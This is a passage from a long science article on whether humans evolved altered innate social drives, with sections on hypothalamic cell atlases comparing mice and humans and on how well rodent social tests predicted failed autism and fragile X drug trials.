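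Mice are a poor guide to this cell type, even though their striatum also contains neurons with the enzyme. *Conservation, alteration, and redistribution of mammalian striatal interneurons* concludes that the mouse cells are a modified form of a different type, the TAC3 interneuron, and not the counterpart of the primate cells. *Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum* found both types in bats, so neither is limited to one group of mammals. A mouse experiment on these neurons could therefore produce a clear result that does not apply to the cells that became more numerous in humans.

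Connections from the cortex to subcortical regions have changed too. *Human resilience depends on distinctively human brain circuitry and development* describes the basic circuit between the ventral tegmental area, nucleus accumbens and amygdala as largely the same in rodents and humans, but with far more inputs from the prefrontal cortex in humans. Some of these inputs appear stronger in people than in monkeys. They would give learned ideas more influence over old reactions. But an expanding cortex would probably send out more fibres anyway, so it is difficult to separate this change from growth of the cortex itself.

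### Looking for altered drives

There is much less evidence about the hypothalamus and brainstem, partly because few studies have looked there. Sousa and colleagues sampled 16 brain regions but neither of these, and Blostein and colleagues measured only the striatum, thalamus and globus pallidus. Neighbouring parts of a small brainstem structure can evolve separately. *Phylogenetic reduction of the magnocellular red nucleus in primates* reports that one part of the red nucleus, which helps control movement, shrank relative to brain size in the ancestors of apes and humans, while the other part showed no clear shift. Nobody has shown a similar change in a cell group that drives social behaviour.

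The genes for oxytocin and vasopressin receptors are another place to look for human social novelty. In 2005 Elizabeth Hammock and Larry Young reported that humans and bonobos have a stretch of DNA near one vasopressin receptor gene that chimpanzees lack, but later work found it in some chimpanzees. The difference could contribute to bonobos' greater tolerance, but one stretch of DNA in three species is very little evidence, and its effect in the ape brain is unknown.

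The self-domestication hypothesis would explain why drives might have changed. Richard Wrangham, Brian Hare and others argue that human evolution favoured people who were slow to anger, much as breeders favoured tame animals. In Wrangham's account, groups of men killed violent, domineering members, which selected against hot-tempered aggression but not against planned violence. Living people have smaller faces and lighter brows than Neanderthals and earlier humans, and dogs differ from wolves in somewhat similar ways.

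Supporters also cite an experiment that Dmitry Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959, in which he bred silver foxes only for tameness. By the tenth generation, about 18% of the pups sought out people, whimpered for attention and licked them. Some of the foxes had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches. In 2014, Adam Wilkins, Wrangham and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that selection for tameness reduces the supply of neural crest cells, which in an embryo give rise to pigment cells, parts of the face and the part of the adrenal gland that makes adrenaline. If so, a single change in development could produce both a calm temperament and the physical traits.

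There are several objections. Kathryn Lord and colleagues showed in 2020 that the Siberian foxes came from Canadian fur farms, where breeders had already selected for some of the traits, and that few domesticated species have all of them. Human faces could have become smaller because people began to cook their food. Selection for temperament may also affect more than deep brain structures. In 2021 Erin Hecht and colleagues reported that both the tame foxes and a line bred for aggression had more grey matter than ordinary farm foxes in several areas, including the prefrontal cortex and amygdala.

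The fox experiment remains good evidence that selection can change a social reaction within a few generations. Whether selection did so in humans is much less certain. Even if it did, being slower to anger would explain why people tolerate strangers but not why they feel shame or correct one another's behaviour.

### Brains without a cortex

Animals that lose their cortex keep much of their social behaviour. Philip Bard showed in 1928 that cats without a cortex respond to the slightest touch with rage, and that the full display disappears if the back of the hypothalamus is also removed. In 1981 Michael Murphy, Paul MacLean and Sue Hamilton reported that hamsters whose neocortex they had destroyed at birth grew up to play and care for their young much as normal hamsters do. When the damage included evolutionarily older cortex along the midline, the animals did not play and were poorer mothers.

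In the 1990s, the laboratories of Jaak Panksepp and Sergio Pellis found that rats whose cortex was removed soon after birth still play-fought, although they pinned each other less often. Panksepp once gave each of 16 students an intact rat and a rat without a cortex and asked which was normal. Twelve chose the rat without a cortex, perhaps because it was more active.

In 2007 the neuroscientist Björn Merker described children with hydranencephaly, a condition that destroys most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth and leaves fluid in their place. He had spent a week with five of these children and their families. The children smiled and laughed, and they preferred some people to others. One three-year-old looked delighted when her parents put her baby brother in her arms. Alan Shewmon and colleagues had reported in 1999 that four children with a similar lack of cortex could tell familiar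 people from strangers.

Merker argued from such cases that consciousness does not depend on the cortex. The cases also suggest that structures below the cortex can produce attachment and pleasure in company. However, the observations are informal, and most of these children have some remaining cortex, though it may not work. Parents who know a child well may notice real signs of feeling that a doctor would miss, or they may mistake reflexes for feelings. The brain may also reorganise after such early damage. A rat without a cortex still has a striatum and an amygdala that can learn.

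These cases do not distinguish between the three hypotheses, because rats have the same kinds of reaction and all three hypotheses predict that evolutionarily old reactions would survive without a cortex. If a child without a cortex showed a social reaction that infant chimpanzees lack, that would be evidence for altered drives, but nobody has looked for such a case. The absence of shame or rule-following in these children would not help decide between the hypotheses, since the children could not understand the situations that cause either one.

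In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and others described two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before the age of 16 months. Both lied, stole, showed little remorse and reasoned poorly about moral problems. People with similar injuries in adulthood also behave badly but can usually still explain the rules. This suggests that children need the prefrontal cortex to learn social rules and to care about them. But there were only two cases, and the same problems would appear if the damage kept a social drive from reaching the right part of the cortex, rather than making the cortex unable to learn.

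### Inherited drives or learned motives

Byrnes places the drives below the cortex because of the grounding problem, which is that genes cannot wire a reward to learned patterns. They can wire it to cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose identity is fixed. He thinks the brain needs two visual systems for the same reason. The superior colliculus recognises a few simple patterns from birth, and the visual cortex learns everything else.

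This argument is about where the drives are located, which could be the same in every mammal. The circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* relies on detectors that Byrnes attributes to nearly all animals, so a chimpanzee might have all of the circuit's innate parts. Asterisk goes further and attributes differences between species largely to reward signals, which lead similar learning systems to bury nuts in squirrels and to learn social deception in people. That seems reasonable for squirrels and beavers, whose brains are broadly alike. But humans and chimpanzees also differ greatly in the size of the learning system, so comparing them does not show whether that or the reward signals matter more.

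The opposing view is that people learn most of their social motives. A baby might come to love faces because it sees them when it is fed, and Heyes's account of norms starts from similarly simple rewards. Harry Harlow's experiments of the 1950s are evidence against the simplest version of this view. Infant macaques clung to a soft cloth "mother" even when a wire one supplied the milk, so comfort from touch does not depend on food. But touch is a very basic trigger, and many learned motives could develop from it.

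Experiments on monkeys raised without seeing faces give conflicting results. Yoichi Sugita reported in 2008 that his monkeys preferred faces to other objects the first time they saw faces, which suggests an innate detector. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and others found in 2017 that their monkeys looked more at hands than at faces and had not developed the usual face areas in the cortex. The 2017 result supports Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns its categories, but it weakens the evidence for an innate attraction to faces that would start the learning.

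A 2012 computer model, described in Asterisk, shows how infants could learn to follow a gaze with few innate abilities. Shimon Ullman and colleagues gave the model a simple detector for moments when one thing makes another move. The model used those moments to learn what hands look like, then used hands to learn where people were looking. If infants learn in this way, a species could gain a new social skill without gaining a new social drive. But the model has no motives, so it doesn't explain why an infant would care where people look.

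### Why size cannot settle the matter

Biologists compare brain regions by allometry, the way the size of one part changes with the size of another. The usual formula is

*V* = *a* × *B*ᵏ,

where *V* is the volume of the region, *B* is the size of the brain, and *a* and *k* are constants. If *k* is below 1, the region takes up a smaller share of larger brains. *Evidence for evolutionary specialization in human limbic structures* gives a *k* for the striatum of 0.91 across monkeys and apes together, and 0.69 in a small set of apes. For a brain 3.71 times as large as a chimpanzee's, these predict a striatum 3.3 or 2.5 times as large. Blostein and colleagues measured 1.97. The figures come from different collections of brains, so the gap is only approximate.

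Of the 16 regions Sousa and colleagues studied, the striatum had the most genes whose activity differed between the species. Its size alone suggests that it changed little in human evolution, but a region can change what it does without growing.

The hypothalamus is an even clearer case of how behavior can change greatly without a difference in volume that a brain scan would detect. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Scott Sternson and a colleague made mice eat voraciously within minutes by activating only 800 neurons there, about one in 90,000 of the neurons in a mouse's brain. In 2004 Miranda Lim, Larry Young and others showed that a single gene can also have a large social effect without such a difference. They used a virus to add vasopressin receptors to the ventral pallidum of male meadow voles, which do not normally form pairs, and the males then spent more time huddled with their partner.

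A small change in reward can also have large effects through learning. Suppose an animal with a spare hour can look for food, which gives a reward of 1, or seek company, which gives 0.9. If it maximises reward, it will look for food. If evolution raises the value of company to 1.1, it will seek company instead, and over thousands of such hours its cortex will learn about companions. Without that change, a larger cortex would mostly make the animal better at finding food. Because human childhood is long, even a slight difference in reward would have many years to shape what people know.

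According to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review not yet peer-reviewed, learning regions grow by repeating similar units, while the hypothalamus and brainstem become more complex by adding new cell types. If that is right, comparing the volumes of brain regions would detect changes in the cortex but miss most changes in drives. Evidence for the larger-cortex hypothesis would accumulate faster than evidence for changed drives, whether or not that hypothesis was the better explanation.

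None of this shows that human drives changed. To find out, researchers would need to compare small cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem of humans and chimpanzees, and include macaques to tell whether a difference arose in the human or the chimpanzee line. Mice cannot replace chimpanzees, because a difference between mice and humans could have arisen at any time in the past 90 million years, in either line.

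## Cell types shared by the mouse and human hypothalamus

Researchers compare small groups of cells between species using cell atlases, which sort a region's cells into types by the genes they use. Large atlases of the hypothalamus now exist for mice, macaques and humans. Comparing them is the most direct way to learn which parts of the innate machinery people share with mice.

### How researchers build an atlas

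Nearly every cell in the body has the same genes, but each kind of cell switches on a different set. A gene that is on produces RNA copies, so counting a cell's RNA reveals which genes it is using. Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, built an atlas called HYPOMAP in four main steps:

1. They took frozen halves of the hypothalamus from eight donors and extracted the cell nuclei, which survive freezing better than whole neurons. They added published data from three more donors.
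2. A machine tagged the RNA in each nucleus, so that a sequencer could count the copies nucleus by nucleus. In the new samples, the average was about 4,500 copies from about 2,000 genes. The team discarded damaged nuclei, pairs of nuclei that had stuck together and cells from neighbouring regions, leaving 433,369.
3. Software grouped the cells by the similarity of their RNA counts. The groups form a tree, with 4 broad classes at the top and 452 clusters at the bottom.
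4. Extracting the nuclei destroys the information about where they were. The team therefore laid nine thin slices of tissue, from seven other donors, on slides covered in tiny spots that capture RNA. Each spot covers one to ten cells, and a statistical model estimated which mixture of clusters best explained the RNA there.

The 452 clusters are the atlas's "cell types", but their number depends partly on how the team divided the cells. They merged a cluster with its nearest neighbour if it had fewer than 50 cells, had fewer than five strong marker genes or came almost entirely from one donor. The number also depends on how many cells they collected. One group of hunger-promoting neurons forms a single cluster in humans and five in mice, but the human atlas contains only 373 of these neurons and the mouse atlas 5,244. Tadross and colleagues therefore do not conclude that mice have more types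 of these neurons.

### Matching clusters between species

The team compared the human atlas with *HypoMap*, an earlier, similarly named atlas of 384,925 mouse cells. They kept only neurons and only genes with a counterpart in the other species. For each species, they listed the 2,500 genes whose activity varied most between cells, then used the 1,404 genes on both lists.

From these genes, software gave every neuron a position in an abstract space, where similar neurons lie close together. The team averaged the positions in each cluster and calculated the correlation *r* between every human cluster and every mouse cluster. They then lowered the scores of weaker candidates:

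*r*′ = *r* − (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*),

where *r*ₘₐₓ is the cluster's best score with any partner. A match needed an *r*′ above 0.7. Suppose a human cluster's best mouse partner scores 0.90. A second partner with 0.85 drops to 0.80 and still counts, while a third with 0.78 drops to 0.66 and does not.

Two clusters can match closely and still differ in one important gene. The table gives the average activity of eight genes in an invented pair of clusters. For simplicity, the example correlates the genes directly.

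| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 | Gene 5 | Gene 6 | Gene 7 | Receptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cluster | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Human cluster | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.91, far above the threshold. If the human neurons had as much of the receptor as the mouse neurons, the correlation would be 0.98. If the comparison used 1,404 genes instead of eight, losing one receptor would hardly change the correlation. But a drug that works through that receptor would affect the mouse neurons and not the human ones.

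The method probably also overstates similarity in other ways. The team left out 1,096 of the most variable genes in each species because they were not on the other species' list, and some of those genes may be what sets the species apart. The team also trained the software for longer than usual to move the two species' cells closer together. This helps remove technical differences between the datasets, but it could also hide some real differences between the species.

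### What matched and what did not

Of the 413 human neuron clusters, 131 (32%) had no mouse match, and 70 of the 320 mouse clusters (22%) had no human match. Tadross and colleagues describe the agreement as good overall and attribute some of the gaps to slight differences in the tissue the two atlases cover. This cannot be the whole explanation, because both atlases sampled the middle of the hypothalamus well, and 30 of the 91 human clusters there also lacked a match.

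The team examined appetite most closely. POMC neurons, named after a gene they use, suppress appetite, partly in response to leptin, a hormone made by body fat. Humans and mice both have these neurons, but the receptors on them differ between the two species.

| Receptor | In humans | In mice |
|---|---|---|
| GLP-1 receptor, the target of the weight-loss drug semaglutide | On the main group of POMC neurons, together with the leptin receptor | On a separate group of POMC neurons from the leptin receptor |
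| Calcitonin receptor | On the POMC neurons that match the mouse's GLP-1 group | Not characteristic of that group |
| BRS3, a receptor related to those for the peptide bombesin | Not detected in the main group | Present in the matching groups |
| Angiotensin receptor, on hunger-promoting neurons | High | Not found |

Drugs that activate BRS3 reduce appetite in mice, and researchers have tested them in people as an obesity treatment. Without the human atlas, researchers would have had little reason to suspect that the human neurons differ from those in mice. But semaglutide reduces weight in both species even though its receptor is on different neurons in each, so a difference between cells does not always change a drug's overall effect.

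A receptor that seems to be missing may also have escaped detection. Tadross and colleagues found almost no RNA for one receptor, NPY2R, in cell nuclei, but detected it clearly in tissue slices. They warn that RNA data show more reliably what a cell expresses than what it does not.

One difference involves oxytocin and vasopressin, hormones with well-known roles in social behaviour. A human cluster that probably consists of vasopressin neurons also contained RNA for oxytocin and for tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme used to make dopamine. In mice, these marker genes occur in separate neurons. If the human neurons release both hormones, activating only the oxytocin neurons of a mouse has no exact human equivalent. But these neurons produce large amounts of hormone RNA, some of which can leak from broken cells into the samples of others. The team used software to correct for leakage, but staining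 intact tissue for both hormones would be more convincing.

### Development, position and other primates

Cell types may differ between species because they form differently in the embryo. *Transcriptional conservation and evolutionary divergence of cell types across mammalian hypothalamus development* (2025) compared the developing hypothalamus in humans and mice. The signalling centres that divide the region into parts were conserved, so the basic plan appears to be old. However, one neuron subtype, whose function is unknown, was much more common in humans. Human neurons also made much more use of neuromodulatory genes, which help adjust how other neurons respond. Two types of hormone-releasing neuron may have moved to different places, and dopamine neurons differed between the species in which other messengers they produced.

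These findings suggest that the mouse and human hypothalamus share most of their cell types but differ in their chemistry. Such a difference could change an existing drive without adding a new one. For example, male meadow voles given extra vasopressin receptors spent more time with a partner. However, neuromodulators also regulate sleep, hunger and body temperature, so the extra gene activity may be unrelated to social behaviour.

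The positions of cells in the hypothalamus provide further evidence of what mice and humans share. A 2026 preprint, *Spatial transcriptomics identifies the molecular and disease landscapes of adult human hypothalamus*, presents a three-dimensional atlas aligned to MRI scans, which should help researchers interpret scans of living people. It reports corresponding regions and subregions in the two species, and the same front-to-back pattern of the genes that control other genes. Different kinds of neurons were more clearly separated from one another in humans than in mice.

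Monkeys are an intermediate step between mice and humans. *From identity to function*, a 2025 review, describes an atlas of 465,632 hypothalamic cells from eight long-tailed macaques, which sorts the neurons into 48 groups. HYPOMAP has 413 neuron clusters, but the studies divided their cells differently, so we can't tell from these counts which species has more types. Five of the macaques had obesity or diabetes, and all eight were male, so the atlas is a poor guide to maternal care.

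A 2021 study, *Cross-species analysis defines the conservation of anatomically segregated VMH neuron populations*, compared the ventromedial hypothalamus in mice and rhesus macaques. In mice, this region contains neurons for fear of aggressive rivals. The researchers identified the macaque neurons using macaque versions of mouse marker genes, a sensible way to find shared types that could miss neurons found only in macaques.

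### The search for human parenting cells

Parenting is a good test of whether a mouse's social circuit has a human counterpart, because the mouse cells involved are well studied. Many of them lie in the medial preoptic area and make galanin, a small protein that neurons use to signal one another. According to *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*, these neurons are often active after a mother has cared for pups. Killing them severely impairs parenting in both sexes.

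Galanin alone does not identify a parenting cell, because *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior* notes that galanin neurons in the same area also take part in sleep. RNA sequencing at first placed the parenting cells in a single cluster. *The parenting hub of the hypothalamus* describes how mapping the cells in intact tissue showed that the cluster contained two populations, both active after parenting.

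Logeman, Horvath and colleagues (2025), in *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, focus on the neurons that express both galanin and the calcitonin receptor. These neurons also have receptors for oestrogen, androgens and prolactin, a hormone that rises in nursing mothers. Logeman and colleagues note that earlier studies often selected neurons by one gene, such as the calcitonin receptor, and so mixed several cell types, some involved in aggression or temperature control.

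In marmosets, neurons with the calcitonin receptor also showed signs of activity after infant care. Temporarily inactivating the part of the preoptic area that contains them abolishes infant care in older siblings, which is strong evidence that marmosets and mice share this region and its function. The evidence for a shared cell type is weaker, because in mice the calcitonin receptor marks several types. Fully comparing the marmoset neurons with the mouse parenting cluster would show whether they are the same type.

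Nobody appears to have demonstrated a human match for the parenting cells. Tadross and colleagues focused on appetite, their own field, and do not single out a counterpart. When the University of Cambridge announced the atlas, Jens Brüning, one of the researchers, said it can pinpoint which mouse neurons are most comparable to human ones. The team's supplementary data pair mouse cell clusters with human ones, so a search for a human counterpart should start there.

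Searching by marker genes alone could misidentify the human counterpart of the mouse parenting cells. HYPOMAP contains a human cluster with both galanin and the calcitonin receptor, the combination that defines the mouse cells. But these human neurons lie near the arcuate nucleus, well behind the preoptic area, and they also carry the GLP-1 receptor and are rich in genes linked to body weight, so they are probably involved in appetite. A convincing match would have to lie in the medial preoptic area, carry the same hormone receptors as the mouse cells and resemble the mouse parenting cluster more closely than any other mouse cluster.

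Two species can also have the same cell types in different numbers. Chen et al., in *Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area of behaviorally divergent deer mice*, compared a monogamous species of deer mouse, in which both parents care for the young, with a promiscuous one in which only the mother does. They identified the cell types using an atlas of the laboratory mouse. Four types differed in number, and the monogamous species had more galanin cells. If humans have a matching type of galanin cell, the number of these cells might help explain why human fathers often care for children. Counting them would take more than 11 donors, because the count from one small piece of tissue depends on where the pathologist cuts.

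Finding the match might also require tissue from a particular stage of life. Logeman and colleagues studied a second group of preoptic neurons, which have oxytocin receptors in mothers but not in fathers or virgins of either sex. The change appears to depend on prolactin. Activating these neurons made virgin females quicker to retrieve pups, although silencing them in mothers had no notable effect. Few brain donors die while breastfeeding, so a human atlas could easily include the equivalent neurons but not their oxytocin receptors.

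### What the atlases leave out

Even a perfect match would supply only part of a specification. An atlas lists candidate cells and the messengers and receptors they might use, but it omits at least four kinds of information:

- **Connections:** Yoshihara, Tokita and colleagues, in *Calcitonin receptor signaling in the medial preoptic area enables risk-taking maternal care*, traced the mouse's calcitonin-receptor neurons to brainstem areas that control movement and others that supply messengers such as dopamine. RNA counts could not have revealed this.
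- **Firing:** According to *In vivo recording from calcitonin receptor-expressing neurons in the medial preoptic area* (2025), the same neurons respond to pups and to other females but not to new food or nesting material. To discover a cell's trigger, researchers have to record from it in a living animal.
- **Synaptic strengths:** An atlas can show that a neuron has receptors for a messenger, but not how strongly any particular neighbour excites it. The threshold for escape in mice depends on exactly this kind of strength.
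- **Behavioural role:** Mice have neurons near the preoptic area that promote attacks on pups and are typically active in virgin males. Logeman and colleagues found almost no difference in gene activity in these neurons between virgin males, fathers and females. The difference in behaviour probably comes from the signals the neurons receive.

Connections matter particularly for parenting. The mouse's galanin neurons exchange signals with areas that process scents from the vomeronasal organ, which does not seem to work in adult humans. Human parents must therefore recognise infants in some other way, even if the neurons that produce the care are homologous. These neurons may also have a role beyond parenting. *Amylin-Calcitonin receptor signaling in the medial preoptic area mediates affiliative social behaviors* reports that the same signalling system makes isolated adult female mice seek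 contact with one another. In that case, the name "parenting cells" reflects the experiment in which researchers first noticed them, and the underlying drive might be closer to a wish for company.

Genetics can link some human cell types to a trait without an animal experiment. Tadross and colleagues looked for the cell clusters that made most use of genes associated with body weight in a study of up to 806,834 people. They identified 291 of the 452 clusters, which confirms that the hypothalamus matters for weight but does little to identify which cell types matter most. The same analysis would probably be less precise for a social trait such as the desire for approval, which is much harder to measure than weight.

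Sex differences are also hard to study with so few donors. Tadross and colleagues could not compare men and women properly. In *Spatially-resolved molecular sex differences at single cell resolution*, Mulvey, Maynard and Hansen made this comparison in two regions, including the ventromedial hypothalamus, with four donors of each sex. That is enough to find large differences in gene activity, but not to relate them to how the donors behaved.

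### Dating a human difference

The most useful result so far for social drives is that most human cell types in the hypothalamus have counterparts in mice. If Byrnes is right that innate drives sit in genetically specified cells below the cortex, mouse experiments can suggest what the matching human cells do. The human clusters without a match are candidates for drives that changed in humans, although none has a known social function.

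A comparison with mice cannot show when a human cluster with no mouse match first appeared, so researchers need to look at species more closely related to humans. If macaques have the cluster, it probably predates the split between macaques and apes and cannot explain what distinguishes people from other apes. If macaques lack it, it probably appeared later in the human lineage, but only a chimpanzee atlas could show whether it appeared after the split from chimpanzees.

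No cell atlas of the chimpanzee hypothalamus seems to exist. *Spatiotemporal transcriptomic atlas of hypothalamus across lifespan*, a large database, covers humans, macaques and mice. Even macaque tissue is hard to obtain, according to *Brain Spatial Genomics Atlases*, a 2026 review, and ape tissue is scarcer. But Sousa and colleagues measured gene activity in other parts of the chimpanzee brain, so a chimpanzee version of HYPOMAP looks feasible if zoos and sanctuaries preserve the hypothalamus when an animal dies.

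## How well rodent social tests predict human treatments

Drug trials also test how much mice and people share. Researchers find a compound that changes the social behaviour of mice, or corrects the fault they think causes that behaviour, and then give it to patients. Trials can fail for many reasons. For example, the cells that carry a drug's receptor can differ between species, as they do among the appetite neurons of mice and humans. The most extensive attempts have been in autism and fragile X syndrome, in which a single gene, *FMR1*, is silenced. Nearly all the large trials for these conditions have failed.

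### Face, construct and predictive validity

In 1984, the psychologist Paul Willner proposed the usual criteria for judging animal models while writing about depression. A model can meet one without meeting the others.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example that lacks the others |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The animal's behaviour resembles the human condition | A mouse that cannot smell ignores other mice, which looks like social withdrawal |
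| Construct | The same cause or process is at work in both species | Mice without *Fmr1* have the same missing protein as patients, but only subtle changes in behaviour |
| Predictive | Treatments have the same effect in both species | Antidepressants make mice swim for longer in a tank they cannot escape, which looks nothing like recovery from depression |

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. In *Logical fallacies in animal model research*, construct validity means whether an experiment measures what it claims to measure, while in *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, it means whether the causes in the animal correspond to those in people. Researchers also do not agree on which criteria a model must meet. Belzung and Lemoine (2011), in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, proposed five, including whether the species and strain are suitable.

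Predictive validity is the most demanding criterion in practice. According to *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder*, Willner wanted a model to detect every effective drug, reject every ineffective one and match the drugs' relative potency in patients. Let *π* be the share of candidate drugs that would work in people, *s* the share of those that pass the animal test, and *f* the share of useless drugs that also pass. The proportion of passing drugs that will work in people is then

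*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Suppose 5 in every 100 candidate drugs would work in humans, and a rodent test passes 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It passes 4 drugs that work and 19 that don't, so only about 17% of the drugs that reach human trials will succeed, even though the test seems fairly accurate.

Nobody can estimate *s* for the social difficulties of autism, because no drug is known to relieve them. Researchers therefore have no effective drug with which to check a new sociability test for mice. Jacob, Anagnostou and colleagues note in *Large multicenter randomized trials in autism* (2022) that the two drugs approved for use in autism in the United States, risperidone and aripiprazole, treat irritability.

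### The three-chamber test

The most widely used measure of sociability in mice is the three-chamber test, which Jacqueline Crawley's laboratory developed. A mouse first explores a box with three connected chambers. The experimenters then put an unfamiliar mouse under a wire cup in one side chamber and leave an empty cup, or an object, in the other. Most mice spend more time near the stranger. The mouse can then choose between that stranger and a new one, which tests its interest in novelty.

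Laboratories score the test differently. *Metformin Alleviates Autistic-Like Behaviors Elicited by High-Fat Diet Consumption* uses the time a mouse spends in the stranger's chamber, while *Proteomic-Based Approach Reveals the Involvement of Apolipoprotein A-I* counts a mouse as social when it is within 2 cm of the other animal. In *Transplantation of human iPSC-derived microglia ameliorates neuropathology and circuit dysfunction*, mice could choose between a stranger and a Lego block, and an observer recorded touches with the snout and front limbs. A mouse sleeping in a corner of the stranger's chamber would score as sociable only on the first measure.

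The test's results also depend on where researchers run it. *Methods for Assessing Neurodevelopmental Disorders in Mice* reports that laboratories differ in box size, cage material, test length and how they interpret the results. Standardising all of this might not make the results consistent. In 1999 John Crabbe, Douglas Wahlsten and Bruce Dudek ran six behavioural tests on the same strains of mice in three laboratories, under conditions as similar as they could make them, and still found large differences between sites. They did not use the three-chamber test, but there is little reason to expect social behaviour to be more stable.

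Researchers often treat a low score as a sign of "autistic-like" behaviour. But the caged mouse can hardly respond, so the test measures approach rather than the back-and-forth of social interaction, which many autistic people find difficult. A mouse may also stay away because it is anxious, has a poor sense of smell or has little interest in anything new. *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders* makes the general point that similar behaviours can serve different functions in different species.

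### The social defeat test

The social defeat test is usually a model of depression. In *Lack of metabolism in (R)-ketamine's antidepressant actions*, a male mouse spent 10 minutes a day for 10 days with a larger, aggressive male, a different one each time. For the rest of each day, a perforated screen separated the two, so the loser could still see, hear and smell the winner. The researchers then put the defeated mouse in an arena with an empty wire cage, and again with an unfamiliar aggressor inside the cage. They calculated

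interaction ratio = (time near the occupied cage) / (time near the empty cage).

Mice with a ratio below 1 were "susceptible" to stress, and the rest were "resilient". Other laboratories use different rules. Suppose a mouse spends 55 seconds near the empty cage and 50 near the occupied one, a ratio of 0.91. It would be susceptible in the ketamine study. *Sleep patterns predicting stress resilience are dependent on sex* would leave it out of the sleep analysis because its ratio falls between the cut-offs of 0.9 and 1.1. *Neuron–non‐neuron electrical coupling networks are involved in chronic stress‐induced electrophysiological changes* also requires a susceptible mouse to spend less than 40 seconds near the aggressor, so this mouse would be neither susceptible nor resilient.

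The meaning of the score is uncertain too. *Shisa6 mediates cell-type specific regulation of depression in the nucleus accumbens* calls mice with low ratios "depression-susceptible", while *MiR-182-5p* uses the same kind of test to assess anxiety and social avoidance. The caged stranger usually belongs to the same strain as the attackers, so a mouse that avoids it may simply have learned which animals are dangerous.

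There is some evidence of predictive validity. In 2006 Olivier Berton, Eric Nestler and colleagues reported that weeks of treatment with the antidepressants fluoxetine or imipramine made defeated mice approach others again. A single dose did not, nor did an anti-anxiety drug. Depressed patients also respond slowly to these antidepressants. But this match shows only that the test can detect drugs like those already in use, and the test might miss a drug that worked differently.

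### From rodents to trials

The table lists the main treatments for fragile X syndrome and autism that researchers have taken from rodent studies to large human trials. None of these trials found a significant benefit over placebo on its main outcome.

| Treatment | Evidence in rodents | Human trials | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGluR5 blockers, fragile X | Corrected synapses, learning and some behaviour in mice without *Fmr1* | 485 people aged 12 and over in three trials; 99 children aged 3–6 in a fourth | Carers' ratings of behaviour or mood; in the fourth, communication scored from video |
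| Arbaclofen, fragile X | Fewer seizures triggered by sound; corrected protein production | 297 people aged 5–50 in two trials | Social avoidance |
| Arbaclofen, autism | Restored males' interest in females in mice with a chromosome deletion | 150 people aged 5–21; 122 aged 5–17 | Social withdrawal; everyday social skills |
| Bumetanide, autism | Treating mothers improved the behaviour of their offspring | 422 people aged 2–17 in two trials | Severity of autism |
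| Balovaptan, autism | Its target, the vasopressin system, affects social behaviour | 711 people aged 5 and over in three trials | Ratings of social responsiveness or everyday skills |
| Intranasal oxytocin, autism | Restored social behaviour in mice without *Cntnap2* | 290 people aged 3–17 | Social withdrawal |

### Fragile X syndrome

People with fragile X syndrome make little or none of a protein called FMRP, which limits the production of other proteins at synapses. In mice without FMRP, signals through mGluR5, a receptor for the messenger glutamate, lead to too much protein production, so blocking the receptor should help. In *Effects of AFQ056 on language learning in fragile X syndrome*, Berry-Kravis, Abbeduto and colleagues (2023) count more than 50 papers from over 20 laboratories in which reducing mGluR5 activity corrected faults in mice or flies. They call this the largest body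 of research on any treatment target in a neurodevelopmental disorder.

Three trials of two mGluR5 blockers, mavoglurant and basimglurant, then failed in adolescents and adults. Patients on placebo improved a good deal, which could have hidden a real effect. In a subgroup of 57 patients, those who took mavoglurant looked more at the eyes in photographs of faces, according to *Effects of mavoglurant on visual attention and pupil reactivity*. In 2018, *Clinical Development of Targeted Fragile X Syndrome Treatments* suggested that the trials may have measured the wrong outcome at the wrong age, since the clearest benefits in animals were for synapses and learning.

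Berry-Kravis and colleagues designed a trial called FXLEARN to answer these objections. All the children first took placebo for four months. For the next eight months, half took mavoglurant and half took placebo. Parents learned techniques for encouraging speech and used them for the last six months, so that any improvement in learning could show. Coders who did not know which children had taken the drug scored communication from videos.

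Communication improved significantly in the placebo group but not in the mavoglurant group, although the overall difference between the groups was not significant. Among the children with the weakest communication, those on placebo improved significantly more than those on mavoglurant. A few children in the placebo group who did unusually well may explain this result, but there was no sign that mavoglurant helped on any other measure.

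Arbaclofen, another drug tested in fragile X syndrome, activates a receptor for the inhibitory messenger GABA, which reduces the release of glutamate. An early trial with 63 patients found no effect on irritability, its main outcome, but social avoidance improved. Berry-Kravis, Hagerman and colleagues (2017), in *Arbaclofen in fragile X syndrome*, made social avoidance the main outcome of two larger eight-week trials, and both failed. Children on the highest dose showed a possible improvement (*p* < 0.1). *Clinical Trial Designs for Rare Disorders* later reported that arbaclofen had an effect of more than one standard deviation on social avoidance, which is hard to reconcile with these two trials.

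### Autism

Researchers also tried arbaclofen in autism. *Therapeutic strategies for autism* reports that it restored social behaviour in male mice lacking the 16p11.2 stretch of DNA, measured by how much they sniffed and followed a female in heat. A first placebo-controlled trial found no benefit for social withdrawal, but some participants seemed to improve in everyday social skills. Parellada, San José Cáceres and colleagues then used those skills as the main outcome in a trial of 122 verbally fluent children (*Efficacy, safety, and tolerability of arbaclofen in Autistic children and adolescents*, 2026). After 16 weeks, the estimated advantage over placebo was 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 5.1.

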